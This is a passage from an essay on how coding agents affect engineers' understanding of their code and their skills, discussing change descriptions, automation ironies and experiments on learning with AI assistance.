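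There is some evidence on the reviewer's side. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) analysed 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects and surveyed 64 developers. The developers valued explanations of the purpose and the code because these preserve the history of a change. But the best predictor of whether a team merged a pull request was whether its author had said what kind of feedback they wanted, and pull requests that did this also drew more engagement from reviewers. The pull requests date from 2019 or earlier, so people rather than agents wrote them, and authors who ask for specific feedback may be more careful in general. An agent can only ask for the right feedback if it knows what the author is unsure about.

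Sean McArthur, an open-source developer who writes as seanmonstar, made a similar request in July 2026 in *I want your own words*, which covers bug reports, pull request descriptions and especially review comments. McArthur complains that AI models write far too much, and that their text doesn't show whether the sender understood it well enough to answer questions about it. This is close to Ryle's test, since a person who has a theory can respond to questions. McArthur is torn about bug reports, because a generated report may still alert the project to a real fault that affects everyone.

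Whether a person wrote an explanation themselves is only a rough sign of whether they understand the change. People can write fluently about code they never read, and someone who understands a change well may use an agent to explain it because English is their third language. The explanation's length may be a better clue. Boykis (2026) suggests in *Write for people* that people who can't explain something simply may not yet understand the problem well enough to compress it.

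### Two descriptions of the payment change

Suppose an agent wrote the payment team's retry code and drafted this description:

> This change adds automatic retries for charge requests. It creates a table of request keys and saves a key with every request. If a key is already in the table, the service returns the saved result. Retries go out after 2, 4 and 8 seconds. The change adds nine tests, including one that sends the same charge twice. All tests pass.

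Every sentence is accurate, and a reviewer could learn all of it from the code and the test results. The engineer in charge of the change writes this instead:

> This change retries a charge when we get no answer, without charging the customer twice. Each request carries a key, and a retry with the same key gets the first result back. I considered locking the account during a charge instead, but if the charge went through and we only lost the answer, the lock would be gone by the time we retried, and the customer would pay again. A lock would also delay a genuine second purchase. If a retry arrives while the first attempt is still running, we make it wait, and I'd most like reviewers to check that part. We keep keys for seven days because support staff sometimes resend Friday's failed charges on Monday.

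The engineer was right to reject the lock but had missed the main reason. The original reasons were that a lock would delay a genuine second purchase and that a crash could leave the account locked. The crash is a weak reason, because the team could make the lock expire after a minute. Before writing that a lock would have prevented double charging but had other drawbacks, the engineer has to check the first claim, which turns out to be false. The first request charges the customer and releases the lock, the response gets lost, and two seconds later the retry arrives when the account is unlocked and charges the customer again.

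The comparison also shows that a lock stops a second attempt from starting while the first is still running, which the keys might not do. If the service saves a key only after the charge has gone through, it has no record of the key when an early retry arrives, and it charges the customer again. If it saves the key beforehand, it recognizes the retry but has no result to return yet. The agent's test sends the second charge after the first has finished, so it passes either way. The engineer now has to change the code or at least find out what it does, and knows where to direct the reviewer.

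The reason for keeping keys for seven days lies outside the program. The code shows three automatic retries, all finished within 14 seconds, so an hour would seem more than enough. Only someone who knows what the support staff do on Mondays would keep them for a week. Naur meant this kind of knowledge when he said that a programmer must know how a program relates to the world it serves. Krishnan similarly says that the conditions for undoing a temporary decision often seem too obvious to write down. An author who starts a sentence with "I am doing this until we" has to state them to finish it.

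An agent could have found the first two problems if somebody had asked it why there was no lock, and it might well have found them faster. The team would then have sound code and a sound description. But it might not have an engineer who remembers, when the support team changes its procedures next year, that the payment keys depend on those procedures. An invented example can only show how a gap is found. Experiments are needed to test whether writing makes engineers remember such things.

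### Objections

People can think without writing. Naur's fault-finding programmers understood their system very well and wanted no more documentation. Engineers also work out their reasons by arguing at a whiteboard or programming in pairs. Storey recommends sessions in which developers explain code they didn't write. A long conversation with an agent might also work, if the agent asks hard questions and the engineer answers them.

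This is a good objection to the idea that the text itself matters. The argument still holds if it is about giving reasons to someone who might object, and writing is one way to do that. Written descriptions are practical because every change calls for one and colleagues can check it, but they come late, when the code already exists. Krishnan says that rereading the code to describe it sometimes led to a better change, but writing a design document raises the same questions before anyone has built anything.

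Another objection is that people often skipped descriptions or wrote poor ones before agents did the writing. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Generation of Pull Request Descriptions*, found that over 34% of 333,001 pull requests in popular Java projects had no description. *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* (2022) found quality problems in around 44% of commit messages in five open-source projects. If developers could skip this checkpoint so easily, it can't have been essential to building software. And for someone reading the code two years later, an agent's accurate summary is better than no description.

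The defenders' best reply is that writing the code used to be another checkpoint for authors. Storey argues that even people who write messy code build at least a partial picture of it as they go. There is some experimental support for this. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 participants found planted faults about 20% faster in code they had written themselves than in code they had generated. An engineer in 2019 who left the description blank had still worked through the change by hand. If an agent now writes the code, the tests, the commit message and the description, Laravel asks at what point the author has to understand the change.

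That makes the description more important, but it doesn't make people more likely to write one. Pirouzkhah and colleagues found that descriptions were more common for complex changes and in mature projects, so developers seem to write them when there is something to explain. A rule requiring a handwritten paragraph for every trivial fix would probably produce a lot of bad ones.

In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, Goedecke accepts most of Naur's argument, including that an engineer's theory matters more than the code, and draws a different conclusion. Goedecke agrees that even a conscientious developer who uses agents will have a less detailed theory than one who writes everything by hand. But every theory leaves something out. An engineer may know every line of a service and very little about its libraries, the operating system or the machine instructions. Agents move the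 boundary between what engineers know in detail and what they know only in outline.

In Goedecke's own routine, two or three agents work in parallel, and Goedecke quickly judges whether each result fits a mental model of the whole system. About 80% don't, and Goedecke stops or corrects the agent. The rest get a careful review, and about half of that code goes into a pull request. Goedecke could not reject so many results without that model to compare them with.

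This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that losing any detail is a disaster, but it is weaker for design decisions like the one about the lock. Other people understand operating systems and compilers, but nobody outside the payment team has a theory of its retry code, so if the team leaves that detail out, no one has it. Goedecke's routine also depends on the engineer already having a theory good enough to catch bad work, and an engineer who has always worked through agents may never build one.

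### Can an agent hold the theory?

If an agent could have the theory of a program, the team might not need to. Goedecke gives two reasons to think agents can build one. Agents make working changes to large codebases, which seems to require some understanding, and their logs show them forming, testing and revising hypotheses about a system. Goedecke sometimes races agents to find a bug, and the agents sometimes find it first.

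Sweigart was more doubtful in August 2025, because models then made mistakes even in small programs and could not take in hundreds of thousands of lines at once. The 2026 rewrites of Bun and the Copilot runtime have made the argument about size out of date, although both teams had an existing program to check the results against. It is still unclear whether agents can do this for any codebase, and Goedecke expects them to struggle with truly unusual programs.

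Naur believed that only human beings could have a theory, because having one depends on seeing similarities between situations. He thought nobody could reduce those similarities to rules, any more than they could write down rules for recognising faces or tunes. In 1985 this was a good argument against a computer having a theory, because programs mostly followed rules that people had written. Today's models learn from examples, and software now recognises faces and tunes without anyone writing down the criteria, so Naur's argument no longer rules out a machine having a theory.

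Memory is a more practical obstacle. Goedecke points out that agents can't keep the theories they build and have to start again in every session, so they are always like a new team inheriting a dead program. They rebuild a theory much faster than people do, but only from what the code and documents contain. Because agents remember nothing between sessions, *Knowledge as Code* (2026) reverses Naur's view and argues that the theory has to be outside anyone's mind, mainly in the code, where people and machines can inspect, run and verify it.

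Code can hold much of a theory, especially if its tests express what the program is for. A test could show that two overlapping attempts charge the customer once, and a comment beside it could explain why there is no lock. But somebody has to know the reason and decide it is worth recording, and Sun and colleagues' 63 changes suggest that people seldom record the alternatives they rejected. Agents could take over that job if they remembered what they learned about a system from month to month, which Goedecke expects to be the next big innovation. Such an agent could explain the missing lock to anyone who asked, but someone would still have to tell it about the support staff's Mondays.

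## The case that skills must be practised to be kept

Routine work is also practice, so a person can agree that a task is toil and still want people to keep doing it. In defining toil, Google asks whether a task leaves the service any better, but a task that doesn't may still teach the person who does it.

Suppose the payment team gets two alerts a week about stalled charges. Whoever is on call finds the charge in the logs, works out whether the bank or the team's own software held it up, and restarts it. Google would call this toil. But with six people on the rota, each traces about 17 charges a year through the whole service and learns a good deal about how it breaks. If an agent takes over the alerts, customers are no worse off, but the team no longer gets this practice.

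Engineers learn nothing from some kinds of toil. In *Agentic Skill Decay*, Osmani (2026) traces most of his judgment as an engineer to thousands of small "reps", such as debugging failures and reviewing other people's code. He adds that finishing a task doesn't always count as a rep, because people reflect when something goes wrong and move on when it goes right. By that standard, dealing with the stalled charges is good practice, but handling the fortieth request for more storage is not.

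### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known argument that automation weakens the skills it depends on comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants where computers had taken over much of the control and a human operator watched them, ready to step in. Most steps of her argument also apply to an engineer who directs coding agents.

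First, designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest. These remaining tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and losing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. On the payment team, an agent writes the ordinary changes that would have made the code familiar to the engineer, who still has to fix the fault that appears only when two rare conditions coincide.

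An operator usually has to take over because something has already gone wrong, which calls for unusual actions. Bainbridge concluded that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. An engineer may well have to take over from an agent at three in the morning, after the agent's own repairs have failed and while the system is still charging customers twice.

An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so someone who has spent years watching the controls may perform like an inexperienced operator. They also can't easily tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy handling. Similarly, an engineer whose repair fails can't easily tell whether the diagnosis was wrong or the repair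 was badly made.

Knowledge also fades without use. Bainbridge wrote that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing what happens. People don't retain classroom teaching without exercises. Operators also keep a mental picture of what the plant is doing, and some came to the control room up to half an hour before a shift to build one. An engineer who wrote last week's changes by hand already has such a picture of the code, but one who instead approved thirty changes by agents has to read them first to build it.

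Bainbridge then reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Many engineers who direct agents today are in the same position as those first operators. Sumner, for example, wrote the first version of Bun by hand.

Bainbridge recommended that operators practise by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or by training on a simulator if that was impossible. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has imagined, so training has to teach general strategies. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience in their normal work. Bainbridge saw it as perhaps the final irony that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

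Google's engineers would rightly rebuild a service that raised so many alarms. Bainbridge argues that the alarms also trained the people who handled them, so a team that gets rid of them has to arrange that training some other way.

She also speculated about displays so clear that operators can take in the information without thinking. Research on memory suggested that people remember information they have had to think about, so operators might learn least from the clearest displays. An agent's clear summary of an unfamiliar codebase could have the same drawback.

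### Where the comparison with agents is weak

*AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's paper to office work in which agents do the job and a person steps in when something goes wrong. For software, the biggest difference is that the agent can keep reading logs and suggesting causes while the engineer thinks about a hard case. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and 55% of them used its AI, Claude, for debugging every day, compared with 37% for building new features.

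This weakens the claim that automation leaves people alone with the difficult cases, but doesn't refute it. People still get the cases the agent got wrong or could not finish, and somebody has to recognise that its latest explanation is mistaken. Bainbridge warned that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly and get no practice in being "intelligent".

Software is also easier to stop than an aircraft. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't in a hurry. A software team can often restore the previous version in minutes and then look for the fault without time pressure. For the payment team, restoring the old version stops new double charges but doesn't find or refund the ones already made.

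Engineers who direct agents often have too much to do, unlike Bainbridge's operator, who had too little. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, highlights their estimate that an engineer or researcher would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a week, which has only 168 hours. These engineers practise writing instructions, setting priorities and judging results, but they get much less practice at following a failure through the code themselves.

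### Braverman's argument about control

Bainbridge treated the loss of skill as an unwanted side effect, but Harry Braverman, an American Marxist writer, thought employers stood to gain from it. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he argued that managers separate the planning of work from doing it. A craft worker who does both is expensive and knows things the manager doesn't. Once the planning moves to an office, the employer can hire lower-paid workers to follow instructions and can replace them more easily.

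Braverman's model was Taylorism, the "scientific management" in which managers study a job and prescribe how to do it. As *Defending Marx and Braverman* explains, he thought the same thing was happening to much white-collar work as well as factory work, and he disputed the common view that workforces were becoming more skilled.

The two arguments imply different remedies. An hour of hands-on control in each shift would help Bainbridge's operator, whose employer needs the skill, but would do little for Braverman's worker, whose employer has designed the job not to need it. Bainbridge also wrote that operators reduced to monitoring find the change hard to accept, and insist on high pay as the last symbol of a status the job no longer justifies.

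Some critics read Braverman as saying that capitalism pushes all workers steadily into simpler work, though Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that he himself called that claim too simple. Others objected that he measured modern jobs against the craft worker of early capitalism, or that Taylorism is only one way managers control workers, who may work harder when they have some discretion. The Marxist paper *Toward a Critique of Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (Bon and Bon-Rudin, 1976) argued that he saw industry from the individual worker's position and missed the labour process as a whole.

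That last objection is useful for thinking about agents, because skill lost from one job can appear in another. Coding agents do separate planning from doing, but the agents take over the doing and the remaining engineers keep the planning. Wilmers and colleagues report that hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgment over technical expertise and implementation. For the people who get those jobs, this is closer to the opposite of what Braverman described. However, this is the experience of one company, which sells the agents and has also been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions.

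Engineers can also lose their planning skills if they hand planning over to agents. In *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*, Newport is suspicious of the claim that assigning work to agents is just the next step in programming productivity. Braverman would presumably have asked who benefits if an engineer's job shrinks to passing messages between colleagues and a machine.

### What engineers say they are losing

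In *Stack Underflow*, an essay in the magazine *The New Atlantis*, Jarett Malouf (2026) describes working at a big technology company, pasting colleagues' questions into an agent and rewording its answers. Malouf sometimes types a question to the agent during a meeting to reply without a pause.

Malouf had been coding for over a decade when he took a coding test, partly for fun. The problem was simple, and he could have taught someone the solution, but he could not write it and gave up. He still knew how to design software at a high level but could no longer build a tree, a basic data structure, in Java.

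Malouf calls this part of a "de-skilling epidemic", although he describes skill erosion. His case is hard to interpret. Long before agents, many engineers practised specifically for coding tests and forgot the material after they were hired, and many still do. Nobody tested Malouf a few years earlier for comparison. The skill he lost may also matter least, if an engineer who understands a solution can recognise a bad version of it.

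Some Anthropic staff gave similar accounts in interviews that accompanied the 2025 survey. Their most specific complaint was that they learned less from struggling with problems. An engineer who debugs a hard fault by hand reads a lot of documentation and code that turns out to be irrelevant, but builds up a model of the system along the way. Claude goes straight to the fault, so the engineer picks up less of this knowledge. One engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall the details in conversation, but now has to ask the AI.

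Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it takes coding skills that may fade through using it. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". One person worried much more about losing the ability to use AI safely than about losing the ability to work alone. A senior engineer who had learned "the hard way" usually knew what the right answer should look like, and expected that a beginner would need deliberate effort to develop that knowledge.

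Others felt they had gained. Engineers who had worked only on servers were building user interfaces, and one said that testing ideas faster had sped up their learning. The survey relied on self-reports from volunteers whose answers were not anonymous, and it did not test anyone's skills. At the time, more than half of the respondents said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

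A more recent warning came from Osmani, who now works on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In an essay that TechRadar's *Skills you stop exercising are going to go away* covered in November 2026, he wrote that nothing in his working day forced him to think critically any more, and that unused skills would probably go "faster than you might guess". He often runs several agents at once and wasn't telling anyone to stop using them.

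He described a gradual slide, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic工程师警告：AI越强，人类越容易陷入“认知投降”* (2026), sets out its stages. People start with cognitive offloading and end in cognitive surrender, the two habits Storey distinguished. In between, they stop checking the agent's output before building the next step on it. Someone might read the agent's first report carefully, skim the next, and look only at the outline of the one after that.

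The argument for routine work as training also applies to people who are still learning. *In Defense of Drudgery* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, says the software industry hopes to automate the work of all but the best programmers. It argues that this would cut off the industry's supply of future experts, because every top programmer began as a middling one doing routine work. Its example from research is the literature search, in which people come across ideas they weren't looking for and learn to spot claims that don't fit together.

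The bell curve adds little to the argument about careers, because automating ordinary tasks doesn't remove ordinary programmers from the distribution. The argument holds without it, provided that people become good programmers through routine work and nothing else would teach them as well. Much of the work RAND defends also isn't toil in Google's sense, because routine code can have lasting value.

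The RAND commentary concedes that some drudgery is not worth keeping. Its author learned to draft with pencil and eraser as a student engineer, and thinks computer-aided design made that obsolete "for the better". The commentary offers no test for telling such drudgery from work that builds skill.

### When a lost skill is a loss

Several Anthropic engineers responded to the worry about losing skills. One agreed that their skills were fading but said the skills could come back if necessary, and "I just don't need them anymore!" Another said that talk of getting rusty assumes coding will one day go back to how it was, and doubted that it would. If these engineers are right, their old skills are obsolete, and nobody should spend working hours preserving them.

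The worry about losing a skill is justified only if the skill is still needed, it fades without practice, and the person doesn't notice it fading.

It is reasonable to doubt that coding will ever go back to the way it was, but the engineer who worried about supervision needs the skill now, to work with agents. It is still unclear which skill supervision takes. If a person can judge a retry scheme without being able to write one, Malouf could spare the skill he lost. But Osmani believes that judgment comes from having written and repaired many such schemes, and if so, judging and writing are harder to separate. A team may also need only one or two people with the skill.

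Experiments can test whether skills fade without practice, and studies of doctors, accountants and pilots provide some of the evidence. Skills probably fade at different rates, since Malouf's grasp of design outlasted his Java. Engineers may keep some of the skills they need just by reviewing and directing work. It also matters how quickly a person can relearn a skill, because an engineer with a free month can refresh almost anything, but Bainbridge's operator has to take over at once.

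An engineer who notices a skill fading can practise it, ask a colleague to check a change, or decline to approve one. One of Anthropic's engineers sometimes solves a problem alone, even when Claude could clearly do it, to stay sharp. But engineers get little warning in ordinary work, because the agent always does what they no longer can. Malouf found out only by taking a test that wasn't part of the job. Osmani thinks better models make the loss harder to notice, because they make fewer obvious mistakes and people relax.

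Osmani's *Cognitive Surrender* discusses an experiment by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School in which people accepted the AI's wrong answers 73% of the time while growing more confident. Shaw and Nave measured trust in answers rather than loss of skill, so their result only hints that people may not notice when they lack a skill. The Anthropic engineer who claimed to have lost only minor abilities, such as making charts, and to write critical code as well as ever may be right, but nobody has checked. Noticing a loss is also not enough for someone who has six agents waiting for instructions and no time to practise.

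Even where all of this is true, it isn't necessarily a reason for a team to keep its toil. The payment team could let an agent handle the stalled charges and, once a month, have somebody trace a deliberately broken charge through a test copy of the service without the agent. That would disrupt the team less than a hundred interruptions a year. The real alerts would still have one advantage, because they sometimes involved a fault that nobody on the team had thought of.

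## Do developers learn less when AI does the task?

Malouf and Osmani worry about losing skills they already have, but a recruit who joins the payment team this year may never acquire those skills. Skill formation is easier to test than skill erosion, because an experiment on formation can fit into a single afternoon.

### An hour with an unfamiliar library

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from Anthropic, which sells coding agents and had no obvious interest in the result. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least once a week and had used AI coding assistants, but had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program works on other jobs while it waits for one to finish. Engineers often learn a library like this at work from a short tutorial. To imitate that, the experiment gave each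 participant a problem description, some starter code and a brief explanation of the concepts.

Shen and Tamkin randomly chose 26 people to have a chat assistant, while the other 26 had only the instructions and web search. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could see the participants' code and would write a complete, correct solution on request. After a short warm-up without AI, everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks in Trio, and Shen and Tamkin asked them to work as fast as they could. One task was to write a timer that prints a line every second while other functions run. The other was to write a function that fetches records and handles missing ones.

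Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points, covered seven Trio concepts. People had to find bugs, say what pieces of code do, and explain ideas, such as what happens to a task when another task it started fails. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code, because syntax errors are easy to fix with a web search or an AI query.

The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%. The gap was 0.738 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred if AI had no effect (p = 0.010). Anthropic's summary describes the AI group as scoring "17% lower", and later papers repeat the figure, but the difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter in relative terms. Even 17 points may be slightly high, since the paper gives the difference as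 4.15 marks out of 27, or about 15 percentage points.

The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.391). However, everyone in that group completed the second task, while four people working without AI ran out of time.

The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin think the errors people ran into explain this. The median person ran into three errors without AI and one with it, and more of the errors made without AI came from misunderstanding Trio. Someone who forgets to wait for an asynchronous function, for example, gets a warning that it never ran, and has to learn how Trio starts functions before continuing. This fits Osmani's view of which tasks count as practice. Typing out code by itself seems to have taught people nothing, because those who copied the assistant's code by hand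 did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 people who had AI into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative AI debugging: repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Progressive AI reliance: asked a question or two, then handed over all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
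| AI delegation: had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Conceptual inquiry: asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Hybrid code-explanation: asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation-then-comprehension: had the AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the three low-scoring patterns averaged about 33%, while the twelve in the three high-scoring patterns averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the people who had no AI. This is not enough to conclude that an engineer can let an AI write the code, ask a few good questions about it, and learn as much as someone who wrote it.

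The experiment can't show that the way people used the assistant affected their quiz scores, because Shen and Tamkin decided who got the assistant but each person decided how to use it. Someone who already understood asynchronous programming could easily ask a good conceptual question, and would probably do well on the quiz with or without the answer. Someone who was lost might keep pasting error messages into the chat, take 31 minutes and do badly. Prior knowledge could explain both how people used the assistant and how they scored. So could curiosity, since everyone earned a flat $150 however much they learned.

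The groups are also tiny. The 86% is the average of two people's scores, and it would have been 71% if one of them had scored 30 points lower. Anthropic's summary says the analysis draws no causal link between the patterns and learning. To test for one, researchers would have to tell randomly chosen people to ask about the code before using it.

### How far the result reaches

People took the quiz right after the tasks, so it doesn't show whether the gap would last. Those who worked without AI may have forgotten Trio a month later, and those who used AI might have caught up the next time they needed it. The quiz also tested recall without documentation, which engineers can usually consult at work.

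The assistant was a chat window running a 2024 model, and some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. Working with an agent requires much less of this. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because the least engaged chat users already did badly, but they didn't test agents.

The researchers had trouble keeping the group without AI from using it. In a pilot with 39 people, 35% of that group used AI anyway. In a second pilot with 107 people, about 25% still did, despite firmer warnings. For the main study, the researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Any cheating they missed would probably have narrowed the gap in learning, because it would have put people who learned less into the group without AI. The pilots raise more doubt about other online studies that trust participants not to use AI.

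The two groups were not perfectly matched. Six people in the group without AI got full marks on a five-question quiz on asynchronous programming beforehand, compared with three in the AI group. But the AI group was faster on the warm-up, and adjusting for warm-up time barely changed the result (d = 0.725).

Anthropic's summary misleadingly calls the participants "mostly junior". Of the 52, 29 had been coding for seven years or more and only four for three years or less. Average scores were lower with AI at every level of experience. So the experiment gives little direct evidence about beginners, but it suggests that even experienced engineers learn less about an unfamiliar library when an AI helps them use it.

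### Repairing code after the AI is gone

In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested whether 78 students and recent graduates of coding bootcamps could repair a program, a more direct measure of that skill than a quiz. They had 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing university courses, using a framework in which they had no professional experience. A third wrote it by hand, a third used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and a third used the same model with an "explanation gate".

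The gate stopped people from adding the AI's code until they had explained it. A window asked how the code worked and how it handled updates to the application's data, and a second AI model marked the answer from 1 to 5. An answer explaining that the code sends the course to the database and then changes the screen scored 2 and failed. One explaining that the code waits for the database to confirm before it changes the screen, so that the two can't disagree, scored 3 and passed. The AI marker asked guiding questions after each failed answer, and people needed 2.4 attempts on average. Varda wanted change descriptions to meet a similar standard.

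Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI, planted a fault in each application and gave people 30 minutes to fix it. The fault made the screen show a course as added even when the database had not saved it, so the course vanished when the user refreshed the page. Of the people who had used AI freely, 77% failed to fix the fault, compared with 39% of those who had gone through the gate and 31% of those who had worked by hand.

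Until then, the people who used AI freely had looked the most successful. Their applications scored 92% on automated checks, compared with 89% for those built with the gate and 65% for those written by hand. They finished in 48 minutes on average, compared with 65 minutes with the gate and 88 by hand.

This evidence is closely relevant to the argument over change descriptions, because people had to explain code they hadn't written. But the gate required them to explain how the code handled data updates, which is where Sankaranarayanan planted the fault. Of the people with the gate who fixed the fault, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. Explaining a different part of the application might not have helped them.

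The gate also did several things at once. It made people explain the code, gave them feedback from an AI tutor, and roughly doubled the time they spent thinking about the code, from 18.5 to 36.3 minutes. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that slowing people down might have helped by itself. The comparison with people who coded by hand is also imprecise, because they met only 42% of the requirements and were probably repairing a smaller program.

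Six of the 26 people who used AI freely fixed the fault. They had asked the AI for an explanation 4.2 times on average, compared with 0.4 times for those who failed. This difference matches the high-scoring patterns in Shen and Tamkin's table and has the same weakness, because people chose whether to ask.

### An agent that edits the files

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Half of them had an agent that edited their files directly. The rest had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, and the researchers didn't tell the students that a test would follow.

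The students with the agent built better pages in less time but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on 12 questions about their own code. The questions tested whether students could recognise code they had submitted, explain what a passage was for, and predict what would happen if someone changed it. The agent users did worse on every type except predicting changes. That exception matters because predicting the effect of a change is the closest this test comes to measuring what Naur called a theory of the program.

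Students then had 20 minutes to add features such as a reset button, with only the restricted chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues think the agent's better code made up for its users' weaker understanding. Among students whose original pages were equally good, the agent users did worse at adding features, but that comparison is hard to interpret because the agent had made many of those pages good. A manager who cared only about the next change could reasonably conclude from these results that the team had lost nothing.

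Students who reviewed the agent's work more carefully showed better understanding. The seven who accepted changes file by file got 78% of the comprehension questions right, while the six who let changes through without looking got 62%. But the careful reviewers already knew more about web programming, and they still scored below the average for students who had written the code with the chatbot.

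Oertel and colleagues found a smaller loss of understanding with a chat assistant. Their 35 participants found 88.5% of the planted faults in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had generated and 67% in code they had never seen. Prompting and checking had evidently taught them a good deal about the generated code. Writing the small program by hand took about ten minutes longer than using AI, while finding faults took only 30 seconds longer in generated code than in their own. Several participants expected AI's time advantage to shrink with larger programs.

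Oertel and colleagues summarise a study of 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. Another study, of 15 people, found that GitHub Copilot improved their performance on an existing codebase but not their understanding of it. Studies this small could easily miss an effect as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found.

Experienced developers can also get good results without understanding their code well. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studied ten experienced developers using Copilot. For eight of them, performance and understanding matched. Of the other two, one could not explain code that passed 112 of 136 tests, while the other explained the solution well but passed only 31.

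Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, looked for signs of lower mental effort in students' brain activity and eye movements as they programmed. With AI, one brain signal was lower during the first task and students blinked more during the second. The researchers read both as signs of lower engagement. The study didn't measure what the students learned, so it is at best weak evidence that developers learn less when AI does the task.

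People often know that they are learning less when they use AI. Shen and Tamkin's participants without AI reported learning more, and some of those with AI wrote that they had got lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. Balepur and colleagues' students recognised that they understood less with the agent but still preferred it. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people who rated their understanding higher found faults faster, though 18 of 33 saw no difference between the code they wrote and the code they generated. So people may be more likely to notice that they aren't learning a new skill than that an old one is fading over years. The larger problem in these experiments is that people notice and keep using AI, which makes sense if they never expect to see the code again.

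### Students who learned more with AI

Outside programming, some experiments suggest that AI helps people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Some could use any AI tool and the rest could use none. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that gap could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.068). Their unaided essays that week were also better, by 0.24 standard deviations. Contractor and Reyes put the average effect across 14 other studies at 0.19 standard deviations in favour of AI.

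Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating, since students with AI broke the rules of the first test more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for about a fifth of the gain. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later.

Contractor and Reyes told students to learn and rewarded correct answers with lottery tickets, while Shen and Tamkin told people to finish quickly and paid them the same whatever they knew. In both studies the most common request to the AI was for an explanation, so the difference can't simply be that students asked better questions. Using AI may also remove more feedback from programming than from essay writing, because a program that fails shows its author a misunderstanding straight away, whereas an essay with the same sort of misunderstanding looks like any other essay.

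How students used AI seemed to matter here too. Those who had AI do the work for them submitted better essays at first, but they had lost that advantage when they wrote alone a week later. These students made up only 9% of those who used AI, and they had chosen to use it that way.

Studies of programming courses give mixed results and are harder to interpret. In *Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* (2025), students whose first programming course was built around AI did about as well in the exam as earlier students around the world. They did 11% better on a question that asked them to explain code in plain English, perhaps because they had practised describing code to a model. They weren't a random sample, and the comparison group took different courses in different years. In *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2025), pupils who used a chatbot more, especially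 to get answers, had lower exam scores, but this may be because struggling pupils ask for more answers.

In a statistics course, *Beyond Access* (2026) found average final exam scores of 56.0 for students who didn't use AI, 56.2 for those who used it without restriction and 70.4 for those who used it with guidance. The researchers grouped students by how they actually used AI. The differences in scores could be due to chance (p = 0.185).

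Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, examined the practice records of competitive programmers for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among programmers who reached a major contest that bans AI, those whose records had shifted further toward these signs tended to do better. Yao attributes this to the qualifying rounds, which had already removed people who let AI replace their practice. If that is right, the finding is weak evidence about how AI affects everyone else.

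### Writing an explanation and reading one

None of these experiments compares writing an explanation of a change with reading a good one written by an agent, the comparison that matters to engineers who write their own change descriptions.

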